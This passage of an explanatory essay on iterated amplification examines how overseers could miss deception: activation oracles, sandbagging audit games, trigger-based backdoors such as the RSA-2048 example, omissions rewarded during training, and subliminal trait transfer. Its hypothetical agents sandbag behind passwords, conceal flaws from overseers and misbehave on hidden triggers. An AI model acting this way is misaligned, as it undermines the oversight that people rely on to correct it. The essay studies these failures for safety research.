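Christiano and colleagues also consider richer training data and ways to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data. For each proposal, they find a case in which it could fail. This test is demanding because any plausible failure counts against a method, however unlikely it is. They accept that real models do not reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they expect messier reasoning to make honest reporting harder, if anything. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often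 it would.

### Activation oracles

Researchers can test explainers of this kind if they already know the hidden fact. In 2025, Marks and colleagues introduced auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have knowledge or behaviour that ordinary prompting does not reveal, then see whether auditors can uncover it.

Some tools translate activations into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, covers the logit lens, which applies a network's final step to an earlier layer to show which words the model would predict at that point. A more flexible tool, the activation oracle, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain language.

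Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by adding a small set of trainable weights to a copy of the model they want to read. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. Early in the oracle's processing, the researchers add an activation *v* from the other model to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, after scaling *v* to the length of *h*:

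*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The oracle then processes the altered prompt as usual. It learns from about a million examples. In some, it answers questions about the instructions a model was following, and in others it answers yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations, which requires no human labels. Training took 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with eight billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion.

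In one test, 20 models had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. In two of three such tests, the oracle matched or beat the best method that used no internals, which was to have the model complete a message beginning with words such as "The secret is".

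A test with invented people better shows how much an oracle misses. The researchers taught models six facts about each of 100 fictional characters, such as a favourite food, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only the character's name. The open-weight models could answer more than 80% of direct questions about these facts, but their oracles recovered only about 14% of the facts. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. Fragile knowledge may explain part of the gap, because the open-weight models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

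Each oracle had learned only from the original model's activations but still worked on versions that had received further training. This is the most encouraging detail for iterated amplification, because an amplified overseer would be in a similar position if copies of agent *n* had to read the activations of agent *n*+1. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains why a closely related model has an advantage. A model already computes with its own internal code, while an unrelated model must first learn to translate it. However, the extra training in these tests changed only a few narrow behaviours, and a full round of training would probably change much more.

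The oracles also often give wrong answers, and they do not indicate which answers are uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues never trained them to express uncertainty. An overseer that relied on these answers to score essays would sometimes penalise honest essays and reward copies.

Later work reports higher success rates. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compared an activation oracle with HARP and a sparse autoencoder. HARP is an agent that uses retrieval tools and has no training in reading activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into parts that are each meant to have one meaning. None of the three was given the model's reply.

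| Hidden information | Activation oracle | HARP | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secret the model had learned not to state | 80% | 73% | 51% |
| The user's gender | 91% | 94% | 72% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 21%, because the tests used different prompts and activations. Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the activations from the whole prompt, and found that activations from a single token could work better for the secret words.

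High scores can also be misleading. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle may use the activations to reconstruct the surrounding text and then answer from the text alone, which is close to what a human simulator does. An overseer that already has the essay would learn nothing from an oracle that reconstructs it and judges it as any reader would. Tests in which the secret never appears in the text avoid this problem, so they are better evidence than tests that ask about the tone of a review.

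Further training can make an oracle less useful. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) uses the secret-word models to study oracles that acquire blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle with a blind spot could do well on general tests but fail on the one concept an auditor needs. Iterated amplification retrains its models in every round, so developers would have to retest the oracle each time, including on facts they had planted.

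### Explanations without labelled answers

A reporter might simulate a person because its training rewards agreement with people's answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a different reward. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both models to make the rebuilt activation match the original, so nobody has to supply a correct description.

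The descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training. The researchers also gave the tool to AI agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These auditors did better with it than with the baseline methods and could succeed even without the model's training data. This is useful for an overseer that has an agent's weights but cannot practically search all of its training data.

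A description can earn a high reward while omitting the fact the overseer needs. If the knowledge that an essay is a copy accounted for 1% of the variation in an activation, a description that omitted it could still recover up to 99% of that variation. The two models could also develop a private code, using ordinary phrases to convey information that a person would miss. The descriptions can still be useful, but an overseer could not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that the essay was original.

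In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, another team at Anthropic, looked for the information that a model is ready to put into words. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures an activation's average effect on a model's later outputs across many contexts. This identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", which the researchers call the J-space.

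Patterns in the J-space are small compared with the rest of the activations, but they causally affect the model's reasoning. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. According to a summary of the findings, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, when the researchers blocked the model's use of the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. Fluent speech, grammar and the recall of simple facts do not depend on the J-space.

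The standard examples may fall on different sides of this division. An AI that manipulates share prices has to reason about a plan, so traces of the plan would probably appear in the J-space. An agent that reproduces a passage from its training data may be doing something closer to recall, which might bypass the J-space. The network guard's response to a faint pattern in the traffic might also bypass it, especially if the agent never connects the pattern with anything it could describe. The lens may therefore help an overseer detect deliberate deception but be much less useful for detecting learned habits that do the same damage.

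### Auditing models that someone designed to mislead

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a further test, in which a red team tried to defeat the auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute ran it with two outside organisations. The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

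The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' outputs, trying different prompts and using linear probes. A probe combines a model's activations into a single score for some property, in this case deception. The auditors classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models of sandbagging. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average.

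The auditors made most of their mistakes by relying on outputs and prompts. The deception probes worked better, and correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers across many tests. But odd habits such as double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors had no good way to check which positive results to trust.

False alarms are a bigger problem when real flaws are rare. Suppose one essay in a hundred is a copy, and a probe gives the right answer for 90% of copies and 90% of originals. In every hundred essays, it will flag an average of 0.9 copies and 9.9 originals, so only about one flagged essay in twelve will be a copy. An overseer could use such a probe to decide which essays to examine more closely, but would be wrong to give every flagged essay a score of 0.

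The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, and this time they could train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance. This revealed the sandbagger they had missed, but similar training also improved some honest models, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Removing the sandbagging was easier than identifying which models were doing it. An overseer could remove sandbagging this way without understanding the agent's internals, as long as it could supply a correct answer for the agent to learn from.

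Taylor, Black and colleagues used only one team of auditors, and the red team trained the sandbagging into its models directly. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might reason about it in a way that is easier to detect, or might actively resist the auditors. The auditors were also people working to a deadline, and an amplified overseer could do far more work. Even so, access to every weight and activation was not enough to make these auditors well informed.

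### Inspecting each agent during training

An agent that already knows how to deceive its inspectors may be very hard to catch. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) therefore suggests inspecting the agent throughout training. The amplified overseer examines each new version with interpretability tools and searches for inputs that make it misbehave. If the overseer finds deception early, developers can correct it or start again before the agent learns to hide it.

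Looking inside the agent can reveal problems that no ordinary test would trigger. Suppose an agent has learned to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A tester cannot trigger the bad behavior without the factors, but an overseer that understood the agent's internals could ask what the agent would do if it believed it had seen them.

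In another version of the scheme, the overseer estimates the chance that the agent will do something catastrophic, and the agent is trained to lower this estimate while it learns to imitate the overseer. This constantly pushes the agent towards being understandable, but it also pushes the agent to look safe to the overseer. The same difficulty arises when developers grade a chain of thought. Hubinger considered using the inspection only as a pass-or-fail condition, but decided against it because he expected transparency to be hard enough that the agent would need direct training towards it.

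The overseer is at least as strong as the system the agent learns to imitate, but not necessarily stronger than the agent, which may find a more efficient way to do the same work. Hubinger notes that the agent must do so for the method to be competitive. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it.

He therefore suggests looking for a simpler property, myopia. A myopic agent picks its output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to what the overseer would write, and ignores the output's later consequences, so it would have no reason to deceive anyone for a future benefit. Checking for myopia might be easier than searching for every form of deception, although the overseer would still have to understand how the agent chooses.

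Dai questioned whether the inspector could be trusted, since training might exploit a flaw in the overseer without the agent planning any deception. Hubinger answered that many attacks would depend on knowledge that the agent has and the overseer lacks, and that informed oversight would prevent those. He added that an overseer that was unsure about an agent could retrain it to be more transparent, so the danger was an overseer that was confident and wrong. Dai replied that ruling out one class of attack helps little unless researchers can list all the others. Hubinger agreed, and hoped that a better understanding of transparency would let the overseer accept only agents that it could verify were being open with it.

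They also disagreed about speed. Suppose an attack needs at least *r* training steps to develop. Hubinger proposed that an overseer built from the agent at step *i* should inspect later versions up to step *i* + *r* − 1, before any new attack could be complete. Dai pointed out that a larger *r* should make this easier, yet it gives the overseer more versions to inspect. Hubinger's solution was to test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on, which takes about ten inspections for 1,000 versions. This works only if the overseer can recognise when its inspections have stopped being reliable.

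Hubinger expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the agent. Dai replied that the training process might use far more computing power and could eventually find attacks the agent would never think of. Hubinger accepted this but thought training would remain slow and continuous, so there would always be an earlier agent whose amplified version could oversee the current one. Dai was less sure, because people can sometimes see where a series of small improvements is heading and jump straight to the end. A future training method might do the same, and an attack could then appear in a single step, leaving the overseer no intermediate version to inspect.

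Neither Dai nor Christiano had evidence about future training methods, but Dai's concern is hard to dismiss because iterated amplification is supposed to benefit from advances in machine learning. Developers who rejected a faster method because their overseer could not keep up with it would lose some of the competitiveness that Christiano requires. They could also become less competitive if ordinary training rarely produced agents transparent enough to pass the overseer's checks.

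Another problem is that the agent and its overseer are both weak in the early rounds, so Dai thought that even a moderately sophisticated training process might fool them. Hubinger would rely more on the person in these rounds, who would need tools good enough to understand simple models unaided. Dai noted that this seems to require a high-bandwidth overseer, because even a summary of a model's activations would be far larger than the few dozen words that the low-bandwidth version permits. Hubinger doubted that a low-bandwidth overseer would be competitive anyway, but giving it up removes a safeguard against inputs that could mislead the person.

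### What the training process knew

An overseer could understand everything in the finished agent and still miss that its outputs are deceptive. In *nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger imagines replacing a system that deceives its programmers with a lookup table that lists the system's output for each input. The table produces the same deceptive outputs, but it does no reasoning, so an overseer that searches it for hidden beliefs will find none.

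Real agents are not giant lookup tables, but training can store the results of a search in an agent's weights without storing the search itself. Hubinger thinks this could happen in distillation, when a powerful amplified system produces the new agent. The agent might then have a harmful habit but contain no information about why training favoured it. He concludes that the training process may need to be as transparent as the agent.

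Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, in the sense he uses to define universality, but that the process that produced it may be hard to dominate. He thinks the overseer should aim to dominate that process. So it would need the training data and the earlier versions of the agent, and would need to understand why each change improved the score.

The same thing can happen in the oracle model. The input *x* has 10 bits, so there are 1,024 possible inputs. Training could find an answer for each and store them all in the agent's weights, which would take about 26 kilobytes. The agent would then make no queries when it received a task, so its query log would be empty. To find out where the answers came from, the overseer would need the log from training, which would contain 1,024 queries if training had used the shortcut and about a million if it had searched honestly.

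## How uninformed oversight breaks corrigibility from step to step

If an overseer fails to notice that an essay is a copy, the user gets a worthless essay. In iterated amplification, the same failure can also damage later rounds, because the agent that earned the high score then helps judge its successor. The scheme therefore needs some assurance that every agent in the series will be corrigible, meaning that it tries to keep people informed, in charge and able to correct it.

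### The argument by induction

Christiano's reasoning resembles mathematical induction, which proves that something is true of every whole number by showing that it is true of the first and carries over from each number to the next. Suppose developers have made a corrigible first agent. The step from one agent to the next then runs as follows:

1. Agent *n* is corrigible.
2. A person working with many copies of agent *n* forms a corrigible overseer.
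3. Training selects the behaviour that this overseer approves of.
4. The behaviour that this overseer approves of is corrigible.
5. Agent *n*+1 is therefore corrigible.

Suppose amplification does produce a corrigible overseer, which is an open question. The overseer then wants the new agent to be open with people, and it gives a low score to any deception it finds. But it can still approve of an agent that isn't corrigible, because it approves of behaviour that looks corrigible, and two agents can behave the same way for different reasons. One network guard might send a request to free disk space, while another sends the same request to trigger a fault in the logging software and stop the server from logging an intrusion. An overseer that doesn't know about the fault gives both the same score.

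Informed oversight is meant to close this gap. If the overseer knew what each guard knew about the request, it would see why one of them had sent it, and its good intentions would then be enough for it to give the right score.

Many scoring errors do not harm the induction. If an agent writes a weak essay in good faith and the overseer overrates it, the agent has not learned to hide anything. The induction is in danger when the agent scores higher by hiding something from the overseer than by disclosing it, because training then rewards concealment.

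*Paul's research agenda FAQ* acknowledges this dependence. Even a corrigible overseer can't be trusted to ensure that the new agent is corrigible if the overseer's evaluations are unreliable. Zhu also clarifies that the scheme relies mainly on the overseer's scoring, not on copying one trusted assistant over and over. Imitation alone would lose details, which might be tolerable for one round but not for a hundred. Each agent therefore has to learn corrigibility again, and the overseer must be able to recognise it every time.

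### One omission over two rounds

Suppose agent *n*+1 is learning to audit company accounts. Some payments do not match the bank records, and the agent cannot explain them. A report that mentions such a payment scores 0.7, because the overseer can see that the audit is incomplete. A report that leaves it out scores 0.9 if the overseer misses the omission and 0.2 if the overseer finds it. If the overseer finds the omission with probability *p*, the expected score for leaving the payment out is

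0.9 × (1 − *p*) + 0.2 × *p* = 0.9 − 0.7*p*.

The agent therefore does better by leaving it out whenever *p* is below about 29%. Suppose the overseer finds 80% of the omitted payments that involve a single bank account, but only 10% of those that pass through several. In training, the agent then learns to report the simple payments and omit the complicated ones. It may still be corrigible in every other respect.

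In the next round, the person uses copies of agent *n*+1 to judge the audits of agent *n*+2, and asks one copy to list any payments that do not match the bank records. If the copy leaves out complicated payments here too, the overseer will find almost none of them. The habit might also have spread to simple payments that are tedious to trace, and the overseer would now find only 20% of those.

| Omitted payment | Overseer | Chance of finding it | Expected score for omitting it |
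|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Built from agent *n* | 80% | 0.34 |
| Complicated | Built from agent *n* | 10% | 0.83 |
| Simple | Built from agent *n*+1 | 20% | 0.76 |
| Complicated | Built from agent *n*+1 | 1% | 0.89 |

Reporting the payment still scores 0.7, so agent *n*+2 learns to omit simple payments too. The previous overseer would have discouraged this. It can happen without either agent planning to deceive anyone. The induction fails because agent *n*+1 was not fully corrigible, and the overseer built from it is worse at noticing the same fault in its successor.

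The habit might not spread in this way. The copy's own audit score is not at stake when it helps the person, so its training gave it no direct reason to omit anything. But *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes a pattern in recent research in which training a model on a narrow task causes surprising changes in its behaviour elsewhere. An agent that learns to exploit one weakness in its overseer could therefore become less open in general, or it could learn only to exploit that weakness.

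Developers could keep some copies of agent *n* in the next overseer. These copies would still find most simple omissions, so agent *n*+2 would have less reason to extend the habit. The copies would still miss the complicated omissions.

### How lapses add up

Suppose each round has a 5% chance of a lapse, in which training rewards some form of concealment, and that the rounds are independent. The figure is only an illustration, since the real rate is unknown. If the overseer catches and corrects a fraction *c* of the lapses, the chance that at least one survives over *N* rounds is

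1 − [1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*)]^*N*.

| Share of lapses caught | Chance that one survives over 10 rounds | Over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 99% |
| 50% | 22% | 92% |
| 90% | 5% | 39% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 5% |

An overseer who catches nine lapses in ten makes a large difference over ten rounds, but would have to catch 99 in 100 to do equally well over a hundred rounds. Smaller steps between agents may make each round easier to oversee, but they also require more rounds, so they help only if the lapse rate per round falls enough to compensate.

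The calculation assumes that the overseer's chance of catching a lapse doesn't depend on which lapses occur. Training makes this unlikely. Suppose an agent could conceal things in ten ways, and the overseer can detect nine of them. An agent that picked one at random would get caught 90% of the time. But training penalises those nine and rewards the tenth, so the agent will tend to use the tenth. If it always does, the overseer catches none of its lapses, and the chance of an undetected lapse over ten rounds goes back up to 40%. Developers who tested the overseer on randomly planted lapses would still have measured a 90% detection rate.

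Extra checks may also help less than they seem to. One technique in Zhu's account, reliability amplification, combines agents that are right some of the time into a system that is right more often. If three agents each answer correctly 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote will be right 89.6% of the time. If they are copies that make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 80% of the time. An amplified overseer may contain thousands of copies of one agent, which share any blind spots that agent acquired in training.

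Saunders warns in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that a high-bandwidth overseer, which can read anything, could spread a corrupting argument from one copy to the others. Using more copies also raises the chance that at least one becomes corrupted. If the chance were one in 10,000 for each copy, it would be about 10% for a team of 1,000.

Finally, a lapse that survives can make the next overseer worse at catching lapses. Suppose a lapse survives the first of ten rounds and reduces the overseer's catch rate from 90% to 50%. The chance that another lapse survives during the remaining nine rounds then rises from about 4% to 20%.

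Dependence between rounds doesn't always raise the figures in the table. If one blind spot caused every lapse, and 5% of projects had it, only those 5% would suffer any lapse, but they would suffer one in every round, with no sound overseer left to notice. Treating the rounds as independent is too optimistic mainly because it ignores how training selects for behavior that exploits the overseer's weaknesses and how lapses can build on each other.

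### Whether corrigibility repairs itself

Christiano's answer to accumulating errors is that corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction, meaning that a nearly corrigible agent wants its remaining errors corrected. He pictures the agents walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of balancing on a beam, so a small step to one side doesn't make them fall. Zhu compares a corrigible agent to a person who cares about the truth and looks for ways to remove their own biases. That person's beliefs should become more accurate over time, even if some are strange at first.

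If this is right, the overseer doesn't have to discover every flaw by itself, because a nearly corrigible agent would volunteer much of the information the overseer needs. An agent that had copied an essay from a book, for example, would name the book without waiting for the overseer to find it.

However, gradient descent adjusts the agent according to its score, regardless of what the agent prefers. If naming the book lowers the score from 0.9 to 0, training weakens the tendency to name it. Training therefore pushes the agent out of the basin when the overseer cannot see a flaw. The agent's wish to stay corrigible helps only if it affects training, for instance because the overseer rewards an admission enough to make up for the lost score.

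The basin also corrects only the errors that someone notices. Suppose each round adds 1 unit of error that the overseer or the agent can notice and 0.1 units that neither can. If they remove half of the noticeable error at the end of each round, what remains will never exceed 1 unit. The unnoticeable error will reach 1 unit after ten rounds and 10 units after a hundred. A series of agents could therefore look stable by every available measure while drifting steadily away from what people want.

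One critic said he would accept Christiano's conclusion if developers had a perfect corrigibility meter and used it to train away every lapse. He pointed out that they don't have one, because corrigibility depends partly on an agent's motives, which are hard to measure. Informed oversight would be a large step towards such a meter, so an argument for the basin that assumes accurate correction already assumes much of what informed oversight has to provide.

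The basin may also be wider in some directions than in others, as another commenter suggested, so that an agent tends to correct some small errors but not others of the same size. For example, an agent that is wrong about which shade of blue the user wants can ask, and the answer will correct it. But if it has come to treat a satisfied user as an informed one, it may never ask, because the user seems satisfied.

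*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* compares the process to building a ship for the open ocean with only a lake for testing. The builders would soon fix the leaks and other faults that appear on the lake, but to make a ship that survives a storm after ten years at sea, they would also need to understand how the waves and wear of the ocean differ from those on the lake. The essay argues that developers can likewise fix the flaws they see in today's AI systems but lack the theory to predict how a system will behave after it has worked on many research projects and helped redesign itself. They can train away an example of bad behaviour without knowing whether they removed its cause or only taught the system to pass the test.

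A corrigible system could report the flaws it notices in itself, but both it and its developers would have to guess about flaws that appear only under new conditions. One of the essay's examples is a mind that seeks the approval of an imagined overseer. If the mind becomes more intelligent but the imagined overseer does not, the overseer becomes easy to fool.

According to the essay, better interpretability tools would catch more problems and improve the chances of success, but this benefit would level off quickly, and the approach is "near guaranteed to fail". That estimate comes from counting the ways a design could pass every test and still go wrong later, a method that could overstate the risk, as the essay acknowledges. The argument that testing removes only detectable flaws is much stronger than the estimate. Better-informed oversight would make more flaws detectable, so how soon the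 benefit levels off depends on how much of the agent's knowledge the overseer can access.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubts that training will produce corrigibility accurately enough for the basin to matter. He expects gradient descent to find a system that mostly fits its training examples but behaves strangely on some ordinary-looking inputs. A powerful AI would run into such inputs often, because it searches for unusual actions. Using that AI to train the next one would not remove the errors, because its judgements of what counts as corrigible would contain them.

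He also thinks deference is unnatural for a capable mind. He grants that corrigibility probably has a simpler core than human values, but he compares learning it to building a superintelligence that permanently believes 51 is prime and reasons normally about everything else. Such a mind may be possible, but most ways of reasoning well would lead it to discover that 51 is 3 × 17. He similarly expects an agent to find reasons to stop deferring as it thinks more carefully about its goals.

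His other objection is that the first agent in the series would already be dangerous, because it would have to be very capable to build corrigible successors better than ordinary training can. He is also sceptical that a chain of small steps can reach a goal that nobody knows how to reach directly.

Christiano replied that the method does not have to work on the first attempt, because developers can run many experiments on small systems, where failure would do little harm. He compared the work to writing an encryption program. The first versions may have faults, but once the program works, people can strengthen it for faster computers by changing a setting. He put the chance that alignment is this kind of problem at more than one in three, and thought Yudkowsky was more than 90% confident that it isn't.

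Small experiments would help with faults that show up in small systems, but they would help less with concealment, because a developer who saw none could not tell whether it was absent or hidden. Developers could plant a secret in the agent and check whether the overseer finds it, but a planted secret may be easier to find than one that training has favoured because the overseer missed it. Christiano's comparison with encryption is most convincing if developers can find a method of informed oversight that keeps working as agents become more capable. Without one, the overseer could face a new kind of flaw in each new generation of agents.

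### An agent that waits for RSA-2048

Even perfect informed oversight would not complete the induction, because the overseer can judge only what the agent does in training, while the conclusion that agent *n*+1 is corrigible covers everything it might do later.

Christiano describes an agent that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048. He calls the example silly, and there is no obvious reason training would produce this exact rule. A more realistic agent might behave well until it had the chance to prevent people from correcting it.

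During training, nobody can show the agent the factors, so all of its outputs are good. The overseer can know everything the agent knows about each output and correctly give it a high score. This differs from the case of the copied essay, where the score itself was wrong.

The RSA-2048 agent also differs from an agent that is already scheming. One critic of Christiano's plan described an agent that spends 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% on whether and how to turn against its overseer. An overseer that knew everything this agent knows would know about the scheming, because it is already happening. The RSA-2048 agent may never think about what it will do when it sees the factors. It need not know that it will misbehave, so an overseer could know everything the agent knows and still not expect the change.

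More testing doesn't help. If an agent behaves well on a million randomly chosen inputs, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs drawn the same way. That bound doesn't apply to inputs that contain the factors, because none of the tested inputs did.

Developers need a worst-case guarantee here, an assurance that the agent will not behave unacceptably on any input. Christiano proposes training an adversary to search for bad behaviour and letting it describe a situation without producing the actual input. Researchers call such a description a pseudo-input. An example is "the agent sees the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer would use the agent's internals to predict how the agent would respond in that situation.

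The adversary needs limits on what it can propose, because if it could propose a situation in which the agent has already killed everyone, no agent could count as behaving acceptably. But if the rules are too strict, the adversary may be unable to describe the situation that triggers the bad behaviour. Developers would need rules that always let the adversary find a real fault but still allow a good agent to count as acceptable.

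Another suggestion is to let the adversary make small changes to the agent itself. If the agent contains a rule to misbehave when RSA-2048 is factored, the adversary could delete the condition and check whether the agent misbehaves. This test might wrongly flag a safe agent that models hostile opponents to predict them, since a small change could make it act on an opponent's plan. The test could also miss a rule stored in scrambled form.

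Both methods still depend on informed oversight, because an adversary that finds a dangerous situation doesn't help if the overseer cannot tell that the agent responded badly. So informed oversight is necessary for the induction but not sufficient. A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* similarly distinguished choosing the right target for training from hitting it. He was optimistic that iterated amplification could help define the target, but found the difficulty of hitting it "super-worrying".

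Repeating the rounds could make a hidden trigger more dangerous. If developers initialize agent *n*+2 with the weights of agent *n*+1, the trigger might carry over. The agent and all the copies in its overseer would then behave well for years, but could all start misbehaving on the day someone published the factors.

### What passes from one model to the next

In the closest experiments, models learn from the outputs of other models. These experiments show that a model can pick up a trait from training data in which the trait is invisible. They don't test iterated amplification, because no team of a person and copies of an AI scores the new model.

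Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in work later published in *Nature*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for a certain animal or a tendency towards misalignment, then had it generate unrelated data, such as number sequences. They filtered out any references to the trait, but a student model trained on the data still acquired the trait.

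In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended the animal experiment. In their most striking case, the researchers instructed the teacher to favour Donald Trump. A Qwen student trained on the teacher's number sequences named him in about 78% of its answers to questions about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for a student trained on an ordinary model's sequences. A simple classifier trained to tell a teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

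The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers did, and Qwen students became less likely to name some animals after training on sequences from teachers with a preference for those animals. Most of the traits were harmless preferences that the researchers had deliberately given the teachers.

Filtering by meaning may not be enough for ordinary language either. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, traits passed through faithful paraphrases in which a keyword analysis found no sign of them. They passed even when the text expressed the opposite trait. The paper also notes that transmission can be fragile, since earlier researchers found that it weakened when they reworded the student's prompts.

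These results matter most for the imitation part of distillation, in which agent *n*+1 learns to reproduce answers from a team that includes copies of agent *n*. An overseer could judge each answer correctly and still miss the trait, because a list of random numbers is a good response to a request for random numbers. The problem is the effect of the whole set of answers on the student. Even an overseer who knew everything agent *n* knows might miss the trait, since agent *n* may not know that its answers carry it.

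Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) continued the chain for ten generations in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* to see whether a trait lasts. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to prefer owls and had each one continue number sequences. They kept only the answers made up of digits and punctuation, trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, and repeated the process. When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls every time. Their students did so 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

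After the first step, the rate fell by about a tenth per generation on average. This is encouraging because nobody was trying to remove the trait. In the accounts example, however, each round would reward the omission again, so we would have no reason to expect it to fade.

The tenth generation also shows how a behavioural test can mislead. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, the standing instruction the models had received throughout, these models never mentioned owls. Yet on every prompt, their activations had shifted in the direction associated with the trait. Adding one model's shift to the original model made it mention owls, even without the system prompt. A developer who tested only the outputs in this setting would have concluded that the trait was gone. To detect it, the researchers needed a probe built from models they knew preferred owls, and an overseer looking for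 an unknown flaw would not have such a probe.

The experiment probably overstates how reliably traits survive. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three starting models because those models produced many usable number sequences. They also trained only a small set of added weights, and in one earlier experiment the effect disappeared when researchers trained all of a model's weights.

Other results are mixed on whether traits grow over repeated rounds. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested this, and its title suggests that growth is the exception, since repeating an idempotent operation changes nothing further. The paper also cites cases of growth, including a political bias that became stronger as GPT-2, an early language model, trained repeatedly on its own political documents. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign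 Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that a safe model trained repeatedly on its own safe outputs can become increasingly willing to comply with harmful requests. In that experiment each model taught its successor, without the more capable overseer that Christiano relies on to catch such a change.

One researcher, with funding from Christiano, planned to test the effect of overseer failures more directly. He would add deliberate failures to the amplification system that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei built in 2018, measure how they changed the overall failure rate, and then repeat the test with reinforcement learning. He left alignment research in 2020 after initial experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks. A fuller test would also need agents that can hide something, because random failures by the overseer do less damage than failures an agent has learned to exploit.
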